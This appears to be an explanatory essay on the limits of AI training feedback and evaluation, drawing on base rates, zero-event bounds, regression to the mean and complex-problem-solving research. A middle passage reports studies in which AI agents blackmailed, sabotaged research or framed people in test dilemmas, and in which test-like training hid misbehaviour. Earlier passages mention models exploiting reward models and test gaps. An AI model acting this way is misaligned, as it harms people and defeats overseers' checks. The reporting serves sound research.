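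Developers then have people compare pairs of answers, and train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model scores the language model's answers during training. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives quick feedback on open-ended requests much like those of real users, but the feedback can be inaccurate. A rater who reads a transcript of the call to the advice line could give full marks to a clear, friendly recommendation for an upset stomach, because the transcript doesn't mention the woman's jaw.

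*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains when this weakness is most serious. People can reliably judge some tasks that have no clear criteria, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On other tasks, such as deciding what a body of research implies, human judgment is systematically flawed, so training on ratings removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. The typhoid physician's actions produced the evidence that seemed to prove him right, and a model trained on approval may similarly get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to write creatively, also warns that reward models for such tasks generalise poorly and that language models learn to exploit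 them.

When a task has a checkable answer, a program can replace the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal proofs, factual questions and games as suitable. The program compares the model's answer with the correct one, runs its code or checks its proof, and rewards the model if it passes. This feedback is prompt and usually accurate, although a wrong answer sometimes passes, as when code exploits a gap in the tests. But it is not representative of open-ended use, because the model learns only from tasks that someone has made checkable, just as the recruiter learned only from the applicants who were hired.

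These three kinds of feedback do not normally include the results of a model's open-ended advice. Whether the model learns to give good advice therefore depends largely on how far its other training carries over.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Amodei told Patel that models already generalised substantially from tasks people can verify to tasks they cannot. He compared the growing variety of checkable training tasks to the broad range of text that had helped GPT-2. The aim, he said, is to give a model enough variety that it generalises, rather than to teach it every skill. He had slight doubts only about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

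Skills carry over between different checkable tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained each model on one category of problem and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic problems improved results by 29.1 percent in algebra and 22.3 percent in geometry. Models trained on games did poorly at games but improved by 21.8 percent in algebra.

How a model is trained in mathematics can determine whether it gains or loses other skills. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other areas. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy got a reward for each correct answer. Its average score on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation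 or following instructions, rose from 45.7 to 53.2. Two other copies learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. They also became better at mathematics, but their average scores on the tasks that need little reasoning fell to 21.1 and 29.0. Even the rewarded copy hardly improved at following instructions (from 69.2 to 70.0). Huan and colleagues could mark all of these tasks for accuracy, so the experiment did not test open-ended work.

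Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, included open-ended requests and separately varied the tasks a model practises on and the way its answers earn rewards, which usually change together. They trained each copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic fields, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a checker that compared the model's final answer with the correct one or from a reward model that scored the whole reply. The last column of the table gives the length-adjusted percentage of open-ended replies that an AI judge preferred to those of a reference model.

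| What the model trained on | Source of reward | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many fields | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

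Training only on checkable mathematics greatly improved the open-ended score, from 4.3 to 29.9. But training on chat requests raised it to 61.2, and improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Another model that had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3 on the open-ended test. When Yin and colleagues used a different AI judge, all the scores fell, but the chat-trained model still scored higher than the mathematics-trained one, at 21.9 compared with 8.9.

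These figures measure which replies a judge prefers, and the reward model was also trained on human preferences. Chat training therefore rewarded something close to what the test measured, and the scores unsurprisingly rose. A pleasant, well-organised reply can still give bad advice. The models were also small, answered in a single turn and did no extended reasoning, so larger systems may carry over more of what they learn.

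*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports a method that teaches models to reason from expert demonstrations instead of using a program that checks answers. Poems by a model trained this way beat expert poems in 25.0 percent of comparisons, versus 5.9 percent for the best of the simpler methods.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success at writing or conversation reveals much about harder judgments. People can judge writing fairly well, so models can learn it directly from human ratings, and their skill need not have carried over from checkable tasks. For tasks that people judge badly, researchers can't measure whether a skill has carried over because they can't tell good answers from bad ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts cannot, or completed research whose results are too recent for the model to have seen. Amodei's claim about generalisation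 could be right for much everyday work and still be untested for the judgments that are hardest to check.

### Training on cases like the test

Training can raise a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can achieve its goal by acting unethically. In three tests, the agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

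The researchers wrote new dilemmas like those in the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI agent turned down the unethical option. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the agent in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

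The researchers had more success with material that looked much less like the tests. In these examples a user faced the ethical dilemma, and the AI only gave thoughtful advice. This material produced the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved in 19 percent of the test cases.

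These experiments concern ethical conduct, and most of them trained models with examples instead of rewards, so they don't show how training on mathematics affects business advice. They do show how training can make a test less informative. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

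### Does a theory of human intuition apply to machines?

In *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) apply Hogarth's distinction to language models. They compare the models to human habit and argue that the models do well in kind environments but cannot cope with wicked ones. In one of their examples, a shopper suddenly leaves a chat after seeing some recommendations. The shopper may be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided, and a model with no memory of earlier visits can't determine which. But Wheeler and Jeunen report no experiments, and a human shop assistant might not know why the shopper left either. Developers can also give a model records of earlier visits, and Amodei said that models adapt very well to what they read during a task.

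A better argument for applying the theory, whether or not models resemble minds, is that no learner can extract information that its experience does not contain. An AI system that read the recruiter's files would find eight successes among the ten people hired, and nothing to show how the other 90 would have done. However capable the system was, it could not tell from those results whether the recruiter had any skill. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, a regular domain and a chance to learn its regularities, therefore apply to machines as well as people.

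Misleading feedback can also harm AI systems' performance more than no feedback. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models questions to answer with a search tool and scored the answers from 0 to 100. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate search results, 22.3 when the tool returned no evidence, and 4.7 when it returned the wrong passages. OpenAI's larger GPT-4o fell from 52.7 without evidence to 2.8 with the wrong passages. When accurate results could follow an early misleading one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1. These are older models, and they received the feedback while answering questions, not during training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how models learn.

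Other parts of the theory describe human limits that machines may not share. People use weak cues inconsistently, but a model trained on many past outcomes could have the same advantage over experts that simple formulas have, if it gives similar answers to similar cases. Models also learn from far more material than any person does, though they seem to need it. Amodei pointed out that they train on trillions of words or parts of words, and called this difference from people a puzzle.

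Explicit reasoning may be the most important difference. Kahneman and Klein were explaining intuition, but a model that reasons step by step can do more than recognise patterns. It might notice that the recruiter's files leave out everyone who was turned away, and suggest hiring a few people at random. People can reason this way too, but they often trust their experience instead. Even when reasoning reveals that evidence is missing, someone still has to collect it.

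Some of the cues the neonatal nurses used to recognise infections were not in any medical text of the time, so a model that had read every such text would not have learned them. What it had read about adults might also have misled it. It could have learned those cues from detailed records of many babies and their outcomes, but only if the nurses had written down what they saw.

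## How do base rates limit what a good test result shows?

Suppose an advice line trained an AI system to spot heart attacks, using records of past calls and what happened to the callers. In testing, the system raises an alarm for 95 percent of heart attacks (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 95 percent of other calls (its specificity). Whether staff should believe an alarm also depends on what share of callers are having heart attacks. This is the base rate, or how often something occurs in the relevant population before anyone examines a particular case.

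### When the target is rarer than in the test

Suppose the test used 500 calls about heart attacks and 500 other calls. The system raised 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95 percent of its alarms were right. On the real advice line, perhaps one call in 1,000 is about a heart attack. In 100,000 calls, the system would catch 95 of the 100 heart attacks. It would also raise false alarms on 5 percent of the other 99,900 calls, or 4,995 calls. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9 percent, would be right.

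Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate. Write P(H) for the probability of a heart attack, P(A) for the probability of an alarm, and P(H | A) for the probability of a heart attack given an alarm. The share of calls with both a heart attack and an alarm equals P(A | H) × P(H), and it also equals P(H | A) × P(A). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives the rule:

P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / P(A)

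Alarms come from heart attacks and from other calls, so P(A) is the sum of the two:

P(H | A) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.019

The alarm is equally strong evidence in both settings. It multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 19, because an alarm is 19 times as likely on a heart attack call as on any other call (95 percent versus 5 percent). That turned even odds into 19 to 1 in the test, but on the advice line it turns odds of 1 to 999 into 19 to 999.

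Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied this reasoning to psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than people could make from the base rates alone. They also complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test met this standard.

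Many tests that look good make more errors than always predicting the more common outcome. Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, gave the example of a test that detects 85 percent of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others, in a clinic where 10 percent of patients are psychotic. Among 1,000 patients, the test misses 15 psychotic patients and wrongly flags 135 others, for a total of 150 errors. A clinician who ignored the test and called nobody psychotic would make 100. Changing a test to catch more cases can also increase its total errors. If a new version of a test for schizophrenia caught another 20 percent of the patients who had it, but also flagged another 5 percent of those who did not, it would give 20 more correct diagnoses and 45 more false ones among 1,000 patients at the same base rate.

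These comparisons treat both kinds of error as equally bad, but Meehl noted that one can adjust the comparisons when one error is worse than the other. The test for psychosis catches 85 patients and raises 135 false alarms, so it is worth using if missing a patient is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The advice line's system raises about 53 false alarms for each heart attack it catches. Sending an ambulance after every alarm would make sense only if missing a heart attack were more than 53 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily.

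Staff could instead treat an alarm as a reason to ask more questions. *Prediction*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological assessment, describes an HIV test that gives a positive result for 95 percent of people with the virus and 1 percent of the whole population. If 0.3 percent of people have HIV, a positive result means a 28.5 percent chance of having it. A second positive result raises the chance to 98 percent if the two tests' errors are independent. Asking the same AI system twice may not help nearly as much, because whatever caused the first error could cause it again.

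When the base rate is very high, a judge with no skill can be right almost every time. Meehl mocked psychological reports for saying things that are true of almost any psychiatric patient, such as that the patient had some trouble relating to other people. He called the apparent success of such descriptions the Barnum effect. An AI adviser that tells everyone starting a business to watch their cash flow could likewise earn high marks without understanding anyone's business.

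### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Meehl knew of a clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients in eight years without a suicide. He used it to show that searching test results there for signs of suicide would waste the staff's time. The record also raises the question of how high the risk of suicide could be when none has yet occurred.

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p. The answer is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations. They credited it to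 Hanley and advised using it when n is above 30.

For the clinic, 3/n is 6 suicides per 10,000 patients. An AI system that completes 1,000 test runs without failing could still have a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

The bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing such a clean record. It does not estimate how often the system will fail, and some statisticians object to using it as a cautious estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends expressing what people already know about the risk as a probability distribution, then updating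 it with the clean record. Assuming ignorance still requires choosing a distribution, since after 1,000 clean runs one standard way of expressing ignorance gives an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 and another about 1 in 2,000. But prior knowledge helps only if it comes from similar systems used in similar ways.

Small differences in a test's false positive rate matter most when the target is rare. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, every positive result is correct. If it gives one in every 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9 percent of positive results are correct. Testing 13,000 healthy people without a false positive would not show which rate is closer to the truth, because the 95 percent upper bound would still be 3 in 13,000. At that rate, only 1.7 percent of positive results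 would be correct.

Open-ended use undermines three assumptions behind the 3/n bound. First, the trials must be independent, but 1,000 test runs may consist of 100 versions of each of ten problems. If the system tends to handle all versions of a problem alike, the runs provide little more evidence than ten trials. Second, the test cases must come from the same distribution as the real ones. If 1 percent of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the system fails on half of them, those requests alone will produce 5,000 failures in a million uses, above the bound of 3,000. Third, the testers must recognise failures. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6,000, and in open-ended work they may not know what share they are missing.

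Driving is a useful contrast because crashes are fairly easy to recognise and driverless cars have covered long distances. In September 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo estimated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. Those figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, which was enough for Waymo to estimate the crash rate itself rather than only an upper bound.

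Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's driverless cars were safer than human drivers, with 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police over about 50 million miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The researchers had to decide which crashes to count, and they judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes reported by several companies were serious enough for a person to have called the police. The results varied by place, from 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

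A low average crash rate does not guarantee good performance in every situation. Sataua (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. The company said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so these failures would not appear in its crash statistics. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Fortune that it is also hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles because Waymo's software and vehicles constantly change.

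### When a score is exceptional

Base rates matter for scores as well as alarms. Someone with an outstanding test score will usually be less outstanding at the job, because a high score partly reflects things that do not help with the job, such as luck on the day or a talent for exams. The people with the highest scores have mostly benefited from these things.

People who score far above average on a test tend to be closer to average in the performance it is meant to predict. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and its size depends on the test's predictive validity, r, which is the correlation between scores and performance. If someone scores z standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) above average on the test, the best straight-line prediction of their performance is r × z standard deviations above average. For example, if z is 2 and r is 0.3, the prediction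 is 0.6 standard deviations above average. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a person who beat about 98 percent of people on the test should expect to beat about 73 percent at the job, and has roughly a one in four chance of being worse than average.

People forget to adjust toward the average when they guess that Julie, who read fluently at four, must have equally impressive university grades. Kahneman and Klein call this mistake attribute substitution, because people answer an easier question (how impressive was her reading?) than the one they were asked. If the average grade is 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and Julie's reading was 2 standard deviations above average, matching her grades to her reading gives 3.9. But with a correlation of 0.3 between early reading and grades, the best guess is only 0.6 standard deviations above average, or 3.34.

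Applying this formula to an AI system requires a correlation measured among AI systems. The correlation between doctors' exam scores and the quality of their work may depend on things doctors share, such as years of seeing patients, which a model with the same score has not had. Even a correlation measured among older models might not hold for a new one.

### When a weak test is still worth using

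A test that correlates 0.3 with job performance predicts individuals poorly, but it can still help an employer who has many applicants. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that show how much it helps. According to O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables*, the tables give the share of selected people who will prove satisfactory, based on the test's correlation with performance, the share of present employees who are satisfactory (the base rate) and the share of applicants the employer selects.

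The figures here are for an r of 0.3 and assume that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Satisfactory without the test | Satisfactory if the employer takes the top 10% | If it takes the top 50% | If it takes the top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| 50% | 71% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 91% |

The test helps most when about half of the applicants would do well and the employer can turn most applicants away. Hiring the top-scoring 10 percent then raises the success rate from 50 to 71 percent. If the employer has to hire nearly everyone, the test makes almost no difference.

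Whether a gain in the success rate is worth having depends on the consequences of success and failure, not just the size of the gain. Where only 5 percent of applicants would succeed, choosing the top 10 percent by test score more than doubles the success rate, but 88 percent of those chosen still fail. That might suit a publisher who needs one bestseller to pay for many failures, but it would not suit a hospital choosing surgeons. Where 90 percent of applicants would succeed without the test, using it cuts failures from 10 percent to 3 percent, which could justify its cost if each failure is expensive.

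The same reasoning applies to choosing among AI systems. A developer with ten candidate models may gain a good deal by picking the one with the best score on a mediocre benchmark. The score is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether that model is good enough to give medical advice, because the best of the ten may still be unsafe.

### Do people and AI models take base rates into account?

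Meehl blamed part of the clinicians' poor record compared with formulas on their neglect of base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, he and Rosen saw colleagues mistake the probability of a sign given an illness for the probability of the illness given the sign. For the advice line, the same mistake would be to believe that an alarm is 95 percent likely to be right because the system catches 95 percent of heart attacks.

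Later experiments found the same neglect in many hypothetical problems. In a famous example, people read a short personality sketch of a graduate student named Tom W. and judged which subject he was probably studying. They relied mainly on how closely he resembled their idea of a typical student in each subject and gave little weight to how many students each subject had.

Other researchers found that people used base rates only when the experimenter supplied them, and that even irrelevant base rates then influenced their answers. It is therefore hard to tell whether people understood why the numbers mattered or just used whatever they were given. Experience may help more than being told a number. The physicians at the outpatient clinic overestimated the risk of pneumonia, but they still seemed to take proper account of how common pneumonia was among their patients.

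AI systems can neglect base rates because of the mix of cases in their training data. If developers train a program to classify calls using equal numbers of heart attack calls and other calls, its probabilities will reflect that mix. It may report a 95 percent chance of a heart attack when the real chance on the advice line is 1.9 percent. Developers can correct this with Bayes' rule, but only if they know the base rate on the advice line.

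A language model can apply Bayes' rule, and its training text probably contains many worked examples. But textbook problems state the base rate, so a correct answer shows that the model can do the calculation, but not that it would notice a missing base rate and try to find one. Testers could check for this by leaving out the base rate and seeing whether the model asks for it.

### When no reference class fits

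Finding a base rate means deciding which population a case belongs to. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. The woman who phoned about her stomach belongs to the class of people who call about stomach trouble and to the class of women over 60 with diabetes. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the first group and one in 100 of the second are having a heart attack. If the alarm works equally well in both groups, a caller who sets it off has a 1.9 percent chance of having a heart attack in the first group and a 16 percent chance in the second. A narrower class fits her better but contains fewer cases, which makes its base rate less certain. If only 20 past callers shared all her known characteristics and none had a heart attack, the risk in that class could still be as high as 14 percent.

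Meehl recommended using the best class available and sticking to it. He accepted that every patient is "absolutely, unqualifiedly unique", so any general description will be wrong in places. But clinicians do not know which places, and he argued that adjusting the description by feel would probably make it worse overall. He allowed exceptions for decisive facts. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

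Someone still has to notice a "broken leg", the unusual fact that means a case no longer fits its usual class. Klein considers recognising an abnormal situation a mark of expertise, which would favour relying on experienced people in such cases. But experts cannot always tell where their skill stops, and a person who sees too many exceptions will do worse than the formula.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out another limit to the case for formulas, which is that Meehl's prediction problems need a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Whether the woman is having a heart attack is a question of this kind. The evidence that formulas beat experts does not carry over to what she should do about her husband, because that question does not meet these conditions.

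People who prefer informative priors would combine evidence from several imperfect reference classes and account for the remaining uncertainty. This uses more of the evidence, but two reasonable people may weight the classes differently, and if the kind of case is new, there may be no results to show who was right.

Sometimes the choice of reference class makes no difference to the decision. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as sending an ambulance for nothing, the adviser should send one whether the chance is 1.9 percent or 16 percent. If missing one is only 20 times as bad, the adviser should send an ambulance at 16 percent but not at 1.9 percent. The most useful next step is then to ask whether the caller has diabetes.

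## Are people who solve well-defined problems also good at ill-defined ones?

The dispute between Simon and Jonassen did not settle whether the same people do well at both kinds of problem. To find out, researchers have given students both kinds in class and have had people run simulated towns and businesses that they only partly understand.

### Students who solved both kinds

Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen (1995), in *Cognitive processes in well‐defined and ill‐defined problem solving*, compared performance on well-defined problems, which have a single guaranteed solution, and ill-defined problems, which have several possible solutions, none of them guaranteed. As they predicted, performance on the two was unrelated. They also asked people about their epistemic beliefs, or assumptions about what knowledge is and how people acquire it, such as the belief that every question has one right answer.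 These beliefs were related to performance on the ill-defined problems but not on the well-defined ones. Schraw and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of problem require separate cognitive processes.

The result does not establish that conclusion. Two sets of scores can be unrelated even when the skills are related, if one set is mostly noise, and answers to a problem with no agreed solution are hard to mark consistently. The link with beliefs is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks knowledge is uncertain will probably write an answer that weighs several views, and a marker may reward this whether or not the answer is good.

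Shin, Jonassen and McGee (2003), in *Predictors of well‐structured and ill‐structured problem solving in an astronomy simulation*, gave students both kinds of problem in one subject, astronomy. Students' knowledge of the subject and their skill at justifying answers predicted scores on both kinds. Their attitudes to science and how well they regulated their own thinking, for example by planning and checking it, predicted scores only on the ill-structured problems. Hong (1998), in the dissertation *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation*, reached much the same conclusion, but Hong and Shin are apparently the same person, so this is probably not independent support.

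These results suggest that the two skills are not independent. If knowledge and justification skill raise both scores, students who do well on one kind of problem should tend to do well on the other, at least within a subject. The finding that self-regulation matters only for ill-structured problems is less certain than it sounds. In a class of 100, a correlation of 0.20 is statistically significant by the usual test and a correlation of 0.19 is not, so a trait can be reported as predicting only one score even if it matters almost equally for both.

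### Running a simulated town

In the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues began to study what they called complex problem solving. In their best-known simulation, each participant spent ten hours as mayor of Lohhausen, a small simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, governing it for ten simulated years. The variables affected one another, some were hidden, and the town kept changing even if the mayor did nothing. The mayor also had to decide what it would mean for the town to do well and how to balance competing aims.

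According to *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017), IQ scores did not predict which mayors governed well. The better ones could stay calm and switch easily between analysing details and looking at the whole. Dörner theorized that the others had an "emergency reaction", in which overwhelmed people reflect less, act faster, take more risks, and adopt sweeping explanations that they stop testing. A written test that presents one clear question at a time may never provoke this reaction, so it may not reveal who is prone to it. Shin and colleagues' finding about self-regulation is consistent with this.

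Some early researchers dismissed what IQ tests measure as mere "test intelligence" and proposed that the simulations measured a separate ability. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, object that almost the only evidence for this ability was the lack of correlation between simulation scores and IQ. Scores that measured nothing would also be uncorrelated with IQ, and nobody had shown that people who did well in one simulation also did well in others, or that their scores predicted anything outside the laboratory.

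### How a real relation can disappear

Psychologists call a score reliable if measuring the same people again gives similar results. They express reliability as a correlation between the two measurements, and an unreliable score weakens every correlation it enters:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and skill at governing a town is 0.6. If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and the simulation used to measure governing skill has a reliability of 0.3, researchers should expect an observed correlation of 0.31. In a study of 40 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in 20, so researchers could easily conclude that there was no relation.

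A single run of a simulation can be an unreliable measure of skill, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In 1990, Süß and Kretzschmar therefore had 137 Berlin high-school students do two runs of the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory with 27 variables. The students set prices, wages and so on for 12 simulated months, and their score was the firm's total assets at the end. The second run began with a different factory and different economic conditions. Scores on the two runs correlated at 0.67, which is respectable for such a complicated task. The students also took a long intelligence test that measured four abilities.

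| Ability | Correlation with success in the Tailorshop |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.34 |
| Creativity (producing many ideas) | 0.22 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 0.08 |
| Memory | −0.03 |
| All four combined | 0.22 |

The last row shows another way to miss a relation, which is to use too broad a measure. A general intelligence score combines reasoning, which helps in running a shirt factory, with abilities that don't, such as memory for lists. Reasoning alone accounts for 12 percent of the variation in success and the combined score for only 5 percent, although both come from the same test. Süß and Kretzschmar describe this as a failure of Brunswik symmetry, the principle that a predictor and a criterion should be equally broad and draw on the same abilities. A measure can also be too narrow, as when researchers use a single type of puzzle to represent all of reasoning.

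Vague goals also make it hard to score performance fairly. A student who kept wages high through a bad year, because that seemed the right way to treat the workers, would finish with fewer assets and a lower score despite achieving his or her own goal. Researchers can prevent this by telling everyone to maximise assets, but then participants no longer have to decide what to aim for, which is part of what makes a problem ill-defined. Süß and Kretzschmar accept that standardised scoring needs a clear goal and that people outside the laboratory seldom have one.

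Even a perfectly scored simulation could produce modest correlations. Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving*, simulated people whose chances of success depended only on motivation and intelligence. Each person faced four steps. Motivation set the chance of starting a step, and intelligence set the chance of completing it. In 1,000 samples of 500 people, the two traits together accounted for an average of only 17 percent of the variation in the number of steps completed. Most of the rest was luck, which does not even out over so few steps. So a weak correlation does not show that some other, undiscovered ability is involved.

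### What the pooled studies found

Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, pooled 47 studies, with 60 independent samples and 13,740 people. The average correlation between intelligence and complex problem solving was 0.43, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.49. If both scores follow bell curves, the person with the higher intelligence score in a pair also does better in the simulation about 64 percent of the time. An earlier review by Wenke, Frensch and Funke (2005), also titled *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, found little if any support for a relation with overall intelligence, but a good deal for links with specific components such as processing capacity.

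The average combines correlations that differ widely by kind of simulation. The correlation was 0.34 for lifelike simulations such as the Tailorshop and 0.58 for tests made up of many tiny artificial systems. For the latter, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, cite 0.72 after correction for unreliable scores.

Intelligence tests may predict performance better in the tiny systems for reasons other than the systems' clearer goals and structure. The tiny systems also give more reliable scores, and knowledge of the subject does not help with them. It does help in the Tailorshop, where scores on an economics test correlated with success at 0.36, about as highly as reasoning did. In a second study, Süß and Kretzschmar had university students run a forestry company with made-up trees and pests. Reasoning again correlated with success, at 0.34, but knowledge of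 real forestry made no clear difference. To show how much clarity matters, an experiment would have to vary only the clarity of the goal.

Unreliable scores may explain much of the gap. If the typical lifelike simulation is as reliable as one run of the Tailorshop in Berlin, and the typical intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, then correcting for unreliability raises the correlation from 0.34 to about 0.44, which is still far from 1.

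Lifelike simulations do not predict one another well either. In another study that Süß and Kretzschmar describe, university students ran a power station, the Tailorshop and a high-technology company. Their scores on the three correlated between 0.22 and 0.38, although each simulation was considerably more reliable than that. An intelligence test can therefore predict success in a lifelike simulation about as well as another lifelike simulation can. The test also accounted for almost everything that the three had in common. If this holds more widely, what intelligence tests miss is specific to each ill-defined problem rather than a general skill at solving them, and much of it may be knowledge.

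Hambrick and colleagues call problem solving the essence of intelligence. They expect a broad factor drawn from many intelligence tests to correlate very highly with one drawn from many simulations. Even if they are right, that correlation might be of little use for predicting how one person will handle one problem.

### Are many small problems a complex problem?

The high correlation for tiny systems means little if they are not ill-defined problems. In MicroDYN, the most widely used test of this kind, a person might coach an imaginary handball team. They adjust three types of training, labelled A, B and C, to see how each affects outcomes such as throwing power. After a few minutes, they draw a diagram of the connections and then have four moves to reach a set of targets. A full test contains about ten such systems. The 2012 round of PISA, the international survey of school students, included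 similar tasks.

Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, argued that adding up scores on simple problems does not measure the ability to solve complex ones. They had helped to develop this approach and thought it useful for research on particular skills. Their main complaint was that people can solve nearly every item by changing one input at a time and watching what happens. In one study, use of this strategy correlated at 0.97 with the knowledge that people gained about the systems, so the two measures were practically identical. A consultant can't use the same strategy to restructure a company, because it is impossible to hold everything else still while changing one thing.

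Funke and colleagues were responding to a 2015 study in which Samuel Greiff and others concluded that tests built from small systems were more valid than the Tailorshop. The study compared a single run of the Tailorshop with three tests that had more than 20 tasks in total. It found a correlation of only 0.24 between the Tailorshop and reasoning, whereas two studies with similar statistical methods had found 0.76 and 0.86. Funke and colleagues suspected the scoring, which treated the months of one run as separate measurements even though someone who sets up the factory perfectly in the first month can do nothing for the rest of the year and still score well every month. Kretzschmar (2017), in *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough*, also concluded that the study's design could not show which kind of test was more valid.

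Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017) conceded in their reply, *Sometimes More is Too Much*, that they had used only one lifelike simulation and a narrow test of reasoning, and that school grades might not be the ideal criterion. They rejected the complaint about scoring. They had used monthly changes in the company's value, which Funke and Holt had recommended in an earlier paper, arguing that these changes are not correlated from month to month. They also called repeated runs impractical, because each takes so long and people learn from the first. But the Berlin students completed two runs of about 50 minutes each, and the results were consistent enough to combine.

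Greiff and colleagues also argued that a better measure of complex problem solving ought to correlate more highly with reasoning, because the two abilities overlap. Here they assume what the critics dispute. A plain reasoning test would correlate with reasoning even more highly, but it would not be a measure of complex problem solving.

The critics have the better case on this point. A correlation of 0.58 between scores on an intelligence test and scores on a set of five-minute systems mainly shows that people who do well on one kind of structured test do well on another. The 0.34 correlation for lifelike simulations is more relevant to open-ended work, though noisy scoring probably makes it too low.

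### Is structured skill necessary but not sufficient?

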